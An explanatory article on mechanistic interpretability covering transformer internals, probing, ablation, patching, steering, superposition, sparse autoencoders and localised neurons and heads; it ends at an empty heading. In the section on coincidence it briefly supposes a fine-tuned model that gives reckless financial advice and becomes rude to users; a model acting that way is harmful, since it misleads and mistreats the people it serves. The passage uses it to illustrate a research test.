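# Distributed and centralised processing in neural networks, and whether emergent behaviour is coincidental or systematic

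## Background: how a transformer works and how its insides are tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Engineers choose the network's design and the procedure that adjusts its parameters, then run that procedure on examples until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses the values of the individual parameters, and reading those values afterwards doesn't show how the network works.

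The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what happens in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field's aim as working out how a model computes its behaviour, whereas ordinary testing only records what the behaviour is.

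The first of two questions in this research is where in the network processing happens. For example, a language model will continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A few components might store this fact, so that disabling them would remove it. The whole network might instead produce it jointly, or it might pass through a common store that many parts use.

The other question is how to interpret abilities that nobody planned. Suppose a company trains five models of increasing size and only the largest can add three-digit numbers. Something new may have formed inside the largest model. Or the smaller models' answers may have been getting steadily closer with size, but the test gave no credit for near misses. Or the largest model may have had a lucky training run, and a second model of the same size would fail.

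### One prompt through a transformer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows people outside the field what a model does with their text. One example in the paper is the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" alone into four tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and works only with vectors from that point on.

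The vectors go through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The vector that a layer computes for one token is an *activation*. No layer throws away what came before it. Each one adds its output to a running vector, and there is one such running vector for each token position. This is the *residual stream*. With h for the running vector at one position, a layer does this:

h (after) = h (before) + attention output + MLP output

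Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back; the stream itself does no processing. The stream's vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In a standard transformer, components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally.

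Two kinds of component add to a token's stream. *Attention heads* move information from one token position to another. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes the steps for a single token. The head scores how well each token so far matches the current one, and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1. It passes the vectors of those tokens through a fixed transformation, mixes them according to the weights, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. At the final "of", a head might put most of its weight on the last piece of "Colosseum" and bring over whatever the earlier layers have stored there. Heads can't use later tokens, so nothing about the Colosseum is available at the opening "The".

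The feed-forward layer, or *MLP* (for multilayer perceptron), processes one position at a time. It often has four times as many neurons as the incoming vector has numbers. Each neuron responds to one pattern in that vector and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), these layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

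After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

p (next token) = softmax( W · LN(h) )

where h is the final vector, LN a rescaling and W a learned matrix. For the Colosseum prompt, "Rome" comes out on top. To write more than one token, the model appends its choice to the prompt and runs again.

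A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being about Italy. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A network may represent more features than its vectors have numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition.

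### Training

A language model learns by predicting existing text. At each token, the training procedure computes the *loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. *Scale* means the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. Wei and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

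The parameters start at random values, and the training text is usually shuffled. A single number, the *seed*, fixes these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed differ only by chance. Developers also save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*, which researchers can use to see when something formed. Barez and colleagues note that the checkpoints and training text for the Pythia models are both public. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as conversations with helpful replies.

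### Four ways of testing what happens inside

Researchers use *probing* to test whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. They collect activations from one layer for many sentences, label each sentence for a property, such as whether its subject is plural, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the information can be extracted from that layer.

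A probe is separate from the model it tests, so a good score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*. A layer may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. The probe may also have learned the task itself, since a powerful enough classifier can memorise almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A probe that scores 95 percent on real labels and 90 percent on random ones has a *selectivity* of only 5 points, which makes the 95 percent weak evidence that the layer encodes the property. A low score is also inconclusive, because the network may encode the property in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

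*Ablation* disables something and looks for what fails. The researcher sets the activation of a component to zero, or to its average, and runs the model again. Barez and colleagues score the result as

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component disabled ÷ normal performance)

so a fall from 80 percent correct to 20 percent gives 0.75. The number means little without a comparison. If disabling ten attention heads ruins the model's arithmetic, the researcher still has to disable ten random heads and find the arithmetic more or less intact. The reverse experiment, which disables everything outside the chosen set, tests whether the set is sufficient by itself. A null result is hard to read, since networks often have redundant pathways and another component may supply what the missing one did.

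Ablation can also take out a direction instead of a whole component. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 under the name of amnesic probing. They trained a probe, took its direction w, and removed from each activation the part that lies along it:

h (new) = h − (h·w ÷ |w|²) w

They repeated this with fresh probes until the probes found little, then measured how much worse the model did. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes their control, which removed the same number of directions at random. They concluded that how well a probe can read a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task.

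*Activation patching* copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. An example from Lincroft and colleagues uses three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and token position with the one saved from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference, at least in this context. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. A single patch proves very little, so researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

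The usual measure is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is −4 in the Colosseum run and +4 in the Eiffel run. A patch that brings the Colosseum run up to +2 closes 6 of the 8 points, or 0.75 of the gap. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, among other names (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using a different metric, or altering the prompt in a different way, could lead to a different interpretation. Under the checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), reviewers should therefore repeat the analysis with other metrics, seeds and prompts.

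*Steering* adds something that the model did not compute. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two contrasting prompts, one about love and one about hate, and subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first at some layer. The difference is a vector v. During a new run the researcher adds it to the residual stream:

h (new) = h + αv

with α for the strength of the push. Many later experiments average over a large number of examples instead of using one pair. In the set-up of *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the model always picks its most probable token, so that any difference between outputs comes from α, and a run with α = 0 serves as the control. Steering shows that a direction *can* influence a behaviour. Whether the model normally produces the behaviour that way is less certain, since a push may act on several features at once or work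 through a pathway that the model would not otherwise use.

Ablation, patching and steering are all interventions, and only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe has found. Probes and interventions can give different results. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along a single direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B, but intervention had no selective effect in BAGEL, even when it covered sixteen directions at once. The paper attributes this to the information in BAGEL being entangled with the model's general capacity.

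### Three senses of "distributed or centralised"

People who call a network distributed may mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

"Distributed" can describe how a network codes information. At one extreme, a single neuron represents the Colosseum and nothing else. At the other, a pattern of activity across many neurons represents the Colosseum, and each of those neurons also helps represent many other things. This second arrangement is called a *distributed representation*, an idea that Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986, three decades before transformers.

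It can also describe where a function is located. A function is *localised* if disabling a small, identifiable set of components breaks it, but disabling random sets of the same size does not. If no small set has this effect, the function may be spread widely, or the network may contain spare copies of it. Disabling one component at a time cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

The remaining sense concerns the route that processing takes. Specialised parts of a network could pass results to one another privately, or they could put them in a *workspace*, a small shared set of representations that many parts write to and read from. Everything in a transformer goes through the residual stream, but that alone doesn't make the stream a workspace. Each token position has its own stream, and much of the information within a stream can stay separate. An attention head typically works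 with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger space, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that do not overlap, and so never interact. To find a workspace, researchers would have to pick out a small part of the stream and show by intervention that many different functions depend on it.

A network can be distributed in one of these senses and centralised in another. A single attention head could be necessary for a task and still write its result as a pattern over thousands of numbers, which would make the function localised and the coding distributed. Or hundreds of components could each contribute a little to an answer, all through the same few directions.

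### Three senses of "coincidental", and a test for each

The charge that an unexpected ability is a coincidence is just as ambiguous.

It may mean that the surprise is an *artefact of the metric*. This can be tested by scoring the same models again with a continuous metric that gives partial credit, such as the probability of the correct token, and by trying other test questions. If the sudden jump becomes a steady rise, the original scoring caused the jump. The ability itself remains, since the largest of the five models can still add.

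Coincidence may mean *luck of the seed*. To test for this, researchers retrain the model with different seeds and count how often the ability appears, which is very expensive for large models. A cheaper test continues training several times from one checkpoint and varies only the chance elements after it, but it cannot detect the effects of chance before the checkpoint.

Or it may mean that there is *no common internal cause*. For example, a fine-tuned model might start to give reckless financial advice and also become rude about its users. These could result from two unrelated internal changes, even if together they look like a change of character. To test this, researchers look for a component or direction behind the first behaviour, intervene on it, and check whether the second behaviour changes too. Unrelated abilities should stay the same, and intervening with a random direction of the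 same size should have no effect. A probe that detects both behaviours would not be enough to show a common cause, for the reasons above.

A behaviour is *systematic* if it still appears when the metric changes, recurs across training runs and has an internal mechanism that researchers can trace. A behaviour can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an ability that appears in only two of ten runs depends on the random seed, but researchers may still be able to find the mechanism behind it in those two runs and switch it off. An ability that appears in all ten may be a collection of separate tricks.

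## How information is spread across neurons and layers

### Local and distributed codes

Suppose a network has four units, each on or off, and uses them to record which animal is in a picture. If each animal has its own unit, the network can represent four animals. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each animal is a pattern over all four units. There are 2⁴ = 16 such patterns, so the same network can represent 16 animals.

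The four units can represent only one of the 16 patterns at a time. If one animal is coded as 1100 and another as 0110, a picture of both produces 1110, which may be the code for a third animal. A local code doesn't have this problem because each animal has its own unit.

Distributed codes also generalise. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of the active units. If the pattern for gorillas shares most of those units, the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. In a local code, only the chimpanzee unit's connections change, so generalising takes some extra mechanism. If the distributed network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, and the liking for onions becomes linked to the units that distinguish chimpanzees.

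The same overlap causes interference. When two unrelated items share units, learning about one disturbs what the network has stored about the other. Patterns with no overlap would prevent this but would also prevent generalisation. The usual compromise is to change many connections very slightly, so that the changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones.

The resistance to damage often credited to distributed codes depends on how many of the possible patterns are in use. In a local code, losing one unit removes one animal and leaves the others intact. If a distributed code uses all 16 patterns, losing one unit makes each animal indistinguishable from one other. But if it uses only the eight patterns with an even number of units on, any two patterns differ in at least two places, so all eight remain distinct after one unit fails. A large network has room for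 far more redundancy than this.

Hinton and colleagues also show that broadly tuned units can be more accurate than narrowly tuned ones. If each of n units responds to any point within a radius r in a space of k dimensions, the number of positions the units can tell apart along a line is proportional to n·r^(k−1). For an edge in a picture, described by six numbers, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. This works only if few points are present at once, since many points together activate nearly every unit.

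A network that uses distributed codes can still have specialised parts. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain or network to have separate modules for very different kinds of thing, with a distributed code inside each. They describe this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note published by Anthropic, divides the idea of distributed representation into composition and superposition. In composition, the code for a red circle has a part for red and a part for circle. In superposition, the codes for separate features share the same units. A network can use both, but Olah argues that more of one means less of the other.

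### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the smallest network in which they could watch superposition form. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

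Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

Take three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. The best arrangement for equally important, equally rare features is three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

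A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these arrows have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. If only A is active, at strength 1, the vector h equals A, and its dot products with the three arrows are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. The table shows what happens as more features become active, with b at zero.

| Active features | Read-out for A, B, C | After the cut-off at zero |
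|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the cut-off removes all the interference. With two, both features come out at half strength, and with three, the arrows cancel and the information is lost.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 5 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.004. A network that gave A and B a dimension each and always output zero for C would have an error of 0.05, more than ten times as much. If each feature is active half the time, superposition no longer gives the lower error, because the triangle has an error of 0.56 and the network that ignores C has 0.50.

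Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence in training. They had networks represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, every overlap between features adds to the error, so a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

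Larger vectors have room for many more features. A space of m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. Training also tends to put the overlaps where they do the least harm. The toy networks gave perpendicular directions, where possible, to features that always occurred together, and opposite directions to features that never did.

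Some features are still left out. In a similar toy model with 1,000 features, described in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were either fully stored or hardly stored at all. The amount of superposition also changed with weight decay, a training setting that controls how strongly parameters shrink. How densely a network packs its features therefore depends on both the data and the training procedure.

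The evidence that large language models do the same is indirect. The researchers chose the toy networks' features, but nobody has a list of a language model's features to compare with its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

### Neurons with several meanings

The triangle also shows why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Treat the two numbers in h as two neurons. The second has the value 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. If B is "legal language" and C is "recipes", this neuron's value will rise for contracts and fall for soup recipes. It responds to both topics only because their directions happen to have a component along its axis.

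Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. Elhage and colleagues note that image-recognition networks contain many neurons with one clear meaning, such as curve detectors. They add that these seem rare in language models, though researchers have found some that respond to a single entity.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, even though superposition predicts them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that such neurons can form even in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own.

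There is little reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. If one rotated the whole space and applied the reverse rotation to all the parameters that read from it, the network would compute exactly the same outputs with different numbers in every position. Inside an MLP, however, a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons, although superposition may still prevent it.

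### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, researchers need another one. The *linear representation hypothesis* proposes directions. It has a strong form, in which an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the fixed direction of a feature, and each α is the strength of that feature for the current input. Under the weak form, this holds for only some features.

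Mikolov and colleagues found early evidence for the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. In their word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". The success of linear probes and of steering along single directions also fits the hypothesis. A further argument is that most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. Anything more complicated takes extra layers to decode.

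Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and the months of the year around another. A single direction running from Monday to Sunday would put those two days far apart, although Monday follows Sunday. On a circle of seven days, each step is about 51 degrees, so "three days later" is a turn of about 154 degrees from any starting day. Storing a day this way takes two numbers, neither of which measures how strongly a particular day, such as Tuesday, is represented.

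Whether the circle refutes the hypothesis depends on what counts as a feature. The circle lies in a plane, so a network can still read its two coordinates linearly, but the strong form of the hypothesis fails if each day must have its own independent direction. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on which features one has in mind. Barez and colleagues list several other exceptions and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. They also caution that even when a direction controls whether a model refuses a request, the model may represent refusal elsewhere or in another form.

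### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

Even if the strong form is roughly true, a researcher who can see h doesn't know the directions or their strengths. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network trained to estimate both.

The researcher chooses one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, runs the model over a large body of text and saves the activation h at every token. The autoencoder turns each h into a much longer list z, commonly four to eight times as long for a middle layer, and then rebuilds h from that list:

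z = ReLU(W(in) h + b)

ĥ = W(out) z

Each entry of z has its own column in W(out), and that column is the direction of one candidate feature. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises nonzero entries in z, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few. The columns of W(out) must keep a fixed length, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

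Researchers (or another language model) name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what those passages have in common. They then need to check the label by ablating the feature and steering with it.

The triangle shows why sparsity can reveal the right directions. If A, B and C rarely coincide, almost every non-zero vector lies on one of three rays. A dictionary with one column along each ray can describe such a vector with a single entry, while other sets of columns usually need two. But if A and B often occur together, the autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding a fourth column for "A and B", which represents the pair with one entry at strength 1 instead of two such entries.

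The penalty shrinks the measured strength of features even when the directions are right. For a lone feature with true strength 1, the value of z that minimises the loss is 1 − λ/2, so when λ is 0.2, z is 0.9. Several newer designs avoid this shrinkage. The *top-k* autoencoder drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, with k typically between 32 and 150.

Other failures are harder to remove, and Barez and colleagues describe three:

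- *Dead* features never activate, or almost never. They can make up 10 to 50 percent of the dictionary in a badly tuned autoencoder, which wastes that part of it.
- *Split* features appear when the dictionary gets larger. One feature for "bank" may become "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement, or it may break up into detectors for particular words.
- *Absorbed* features have gaps. A feature for "starts with S" may stay silent on the word "short", because the feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. One entry is cheaper than two, so the penalty encourages this.

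Absorption is the most serious of these for monitoring a model, because a feature with a convincing label can fail to activate on cases that clearly fit the label. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds also learn partly different features.

Recent assessments of sparse autoencoders have been unfavourable. Barez and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) found ordinary probes better at detecting known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that better scores for reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. Autoencoders are still useful for exploration, because probes need labelled examples and so can only find concepts that somebody has already thought to look for.

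Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features. They made artificial activations from known features and checked how many of those features the autoencoders recovered. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

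They also compared autoencoders fully trained on real activations with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values. The random versions scored nearly as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). If a partly random autoencoder can yield features that are almost as interpretable, a sensible label for a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it.

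Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot confirm that the features an autoencoder finds are real, which is a narrower claim than saying the model has no features. Their finding is a reason not to treat an autoencoder's dictionary as a list of the model's parts. The evidence for distributed coding is unaffected, because researchers can observe it in the neurons without an autoencoder. Even a better autoencoder could not settle whether models use superposition, because these methods can produce interpretable features when there is no superposition.

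### One feature across many layers

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) distinguishes the horizontal side of a distributed representation, within a single layer, from the vertical side, across layers. It cites a review of studies of BERT, a 2018 language model, which found information spread over the whole model, with more abstract concepts apparently in later layers.

Vertical spread follows naturally from the way layers add to the residual stream. Let φ be a direction for "is about Italy". Its strength at some layer L is

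φ·h(L) = φ·h(0) + the sum of φ·(output of layer k) for every layer k up to L

where h(0) is the vector the token starts with. Suppose that, at the last piece of "Colosseum", layer 3 adds 0.5, layer 7 adds 1.5 and layer 12 adds 1. The strength after layer 12 is 3. At layer 10 a probe would find the feature at strength 2, although layer 10 added nothing. Disabling layer 7 would leave up to 1.5, or less if layer 12 was responding to what layer 7 had written. In a case like this there is no layer that one could call the feature's location.

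The feature can also move to another position and change form. When an attention head copies information about the Colosseum to the final "of", the head's learned matrices may encode it in a new direction. A later MLP might respond to that direction by adding another that raises the score for "Rome". A probe trained on the first direction would then detect nothing at the final position, even though the model had used the information to predict "Rome".

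A separate autoencoder for each layer handles this badly. It may list a persistent feature again at every layer, with nothing to show that the entries belong together. A *crosscoder* instead reads several layers at once and describes them with one shared list:

z = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + … + b)

ĥ(layer ℓ) = V(ℓ) z + c(ℓ)

A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength in z for a given input, but a separate direction for every layer, stored in the matrices V. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the first layers, grows in the middle ones and shrinks again near the end, those lengths show where the feature forms and fades. If the length stays constant while the direction changes, the later layers re-encode the same information. According to Barez and colleagues, analyses with crosscoders suggest that some features persist across layers and that the model doesn't compute them afresh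 in each one.

Crosscoders still only describe what occurs together. Some even use later layers to help describe earlier ones, which no computation in the model could do. To study how one feature produces the next, researchers use *transcoders*, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of features. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature that reads from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

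Researchers can check a cross-layer transcoder by replacing the model's MLPs with it. When Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this with an 18-layer model, the most probable next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. The modified model can match the original exactly on a single prompt, but only if the researchers freeze the attention patterns and add a correction at each layer for what the features fail to explain.

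## When a function depends on a few components

To test whether a function is localised, researchers disable a chosen set of components and compare the effect with that of disabling random sets of the same size. They also need control tasks to see what else the chosen set affects. Suppose that disabling five chosen heads lowers a model's arithmetic score from 80 to 30, while disabling five random heads lowers it only to 78. If the model's reading score stays at 75 when the chosen heads are disabled, those heads matter specifically for arithmetic. If it drops to 20, they do something that the model's tasks depend on more generally.

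Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used the random control in their search for neurons that respond to one of six cultures. They measured how often each neuron in four language models was active on text from each culture, and kept the 1 percent whose activity was most uneven across cultures. Many of these neurons could have been responding to the language of the text, so the researchers ran the same search on Wikipedia articles in each language and removed the neurons that both searches found. This left 56.7 percent of the culture neurons on average. They then set groups of neurons to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random neurons.

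### Single neurons for single entities

A function is most localised when it depends on a single neuron. Neuroscientists have long debated the *grandmother cell*, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one's grandmother and to nobody else. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar neurons, which they call *entity cells*, in the MLPs of language models.

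They took 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities, and put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron and compared it with the neuron's usual activation on 399 generic prompts:

z = (activation − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

score = (average of z over the prompts)² ÷ (standard deviation of z over the prompts)

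A neuron with an average z of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, but only 10 if its standard deviation is 10. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell for that entity.

This procedure always selects a candidate, so finding one for all 200 entities proves nothing. The candidates' positions are more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99 percent of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers, although the search covered every layer.

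Yona and colleagues tested whether the cells matter by multiplying their activations by factors from 1 down to −3. With the Obama cell at −3, a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 had a selective effect of this kind without disrupting the model generally. The other 69 failed the checks, including the candidates for George Washington, Mark Twain, China, Italy and California. Candidates for people passed less often than candidates for places, at 54 percent compared with 68 percent.

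A factor of 0 would be ordinary ablation, whereas a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's usual output and triples its strength. The result shows that the neuron can block recall, but not that recall normally depends on it.

The second experiment did the reverse. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and then activated one cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included. With the right cell active, a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens in 63.3 percent of cases. With another entity's cell, or with the average vector alone, the figure was 1.8 percent. Activating more cells barely helped. The researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths separately for each entity, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the result.

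Misspellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to the same cell, and "Paris" mostly led to one cell across several scripts. But not every cell is specific to one entity. In the paper's list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

Results in other model families were much weaker:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, cells that also passed the activation test |
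|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a cell also affected the control entity. The search considers only one neuron at a time, so it cannot find groups of neurons, which these models may use to identify entities.

Even in Qwen, an entity cell only adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, and later layers have to turn that vector into facts about the entity, such as a spouse or a birthplace. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points to knowledge that the network stores in a distributed way.

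### A few attention heads

Researchers can find the attention heads that an ability such as arithmetic depends on by disabling each head in turn. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so choosing the five most damaging to disable, one at a time, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) achieved most of the same result with 100 evaluations.

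In each evaluation they disabled about 20 heads at once, chosen so that every head was off in roughly two of the 100 runs. They measured accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, and fitted the equation

accuracy = baseline + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

where m is 1 if the run disabled that head and 0 otherwise, and x is the effect of losing the head. A hundred measurements cannot normally determine 1,024 unknowns, but they can come close if nearly all of the unknowns are zero. This is the idea behind *compressed sensing*. The fitting procedure uses the same kind of penalty as a sparse autoencoder, which pushes most of the x values to zero. In theory, the number of measurements grows with k·log(N/k), for k important heads out of N. With 5 out of 1,024 that expression is only about 27.

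The researchers then disabled the five heads with the most negative effects and ran the full tests. They did this in six models for maths, writing code, swearing and rhyming. The table gives the models' accuracies for maths and code before and after ablation, and the share of the original accuracy lost.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Share lost | Code (MBPP) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 69% | 32.2 → 25.3 | 21% |
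| Llama 3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 62% | 46.2 → 35.8 | 23% |
| Llama 8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 52% | 58.4 → 46.7 | 20% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 50% | 53.6 → 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 73% | 37.6 → 2.7 | 93% |
| Qwen 14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 51% | 36.0 → 0.0 | 100% |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by less than 4 points in every case. Removing five random heads from Llama 8B lowered accuracy by about 6 points on GSM8K, with a standard deviation also of about 6 points, and by under 3 points on each of seven other benchmarks. The evidence that maths is localised in this model is strong. Removing the heads chosen on GSM8K also lowered its score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points. Two heads alone accounted for 35 of the 41 points lost on GSM8K, and Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already identified the same two in a study of arithmetic.

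It is less certain that the other heads belong in the five. When Bair and colleagues compared their five maths heads with the top five found by disabling heads individually, only a third matched. And in Llama 1B, disabling the heads lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points but the arithmetic score by only 2, so it would be wrong to call them "maths heads".

Some heads mattered for almost every task. Disabling one head in the second layer of Llama 8B cut accuracy by 81 points in maths, 63 in code and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model began to repeat itself. Bair and colleagues call these *universal heads*. One of them puts nearly all its attention on the marker that opens the text, which suggests a general support role. The search for a particular task's heads sometimes returned universal heads, which the researchers removed from the list, so the small losses on control tasks are partly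 a result of selection. Some individual changes were also larger than the averages suggest. Without its code heads, Qwen 7B lost 9 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation.

The control tasks are also weak controls for code because the model chooses between given answers in all four, whereas it has to write a program in both code tests. A head that helped with any long, carefully formatted output would therefore look like a code head.

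The table gives little support for Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise abilities more strongly. On maths, the three Llama models lost 23, 41 and 41 points, from smallest to largest, but the smallest started with the lowest accuracy, and the share of the original score lost fell as size increased. Among the Qwen models, the middle-sized one lost the most.

Their better evidence on scale comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3B and 1B, disabling a single head reduced accuracy on WMDP to about the level of guessing. The same ablation did equal damage to accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but had little effect on most other tasks, so the head evidently handles something about the format of the questions. Testing only hazardous biology could have suggested that the model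 kept this knowledge in one head. In Llama 8B, Bair and colleagues found no single head or small set of heads whose removal did much damage to accuracy on WMDP.

### When random neurons work too

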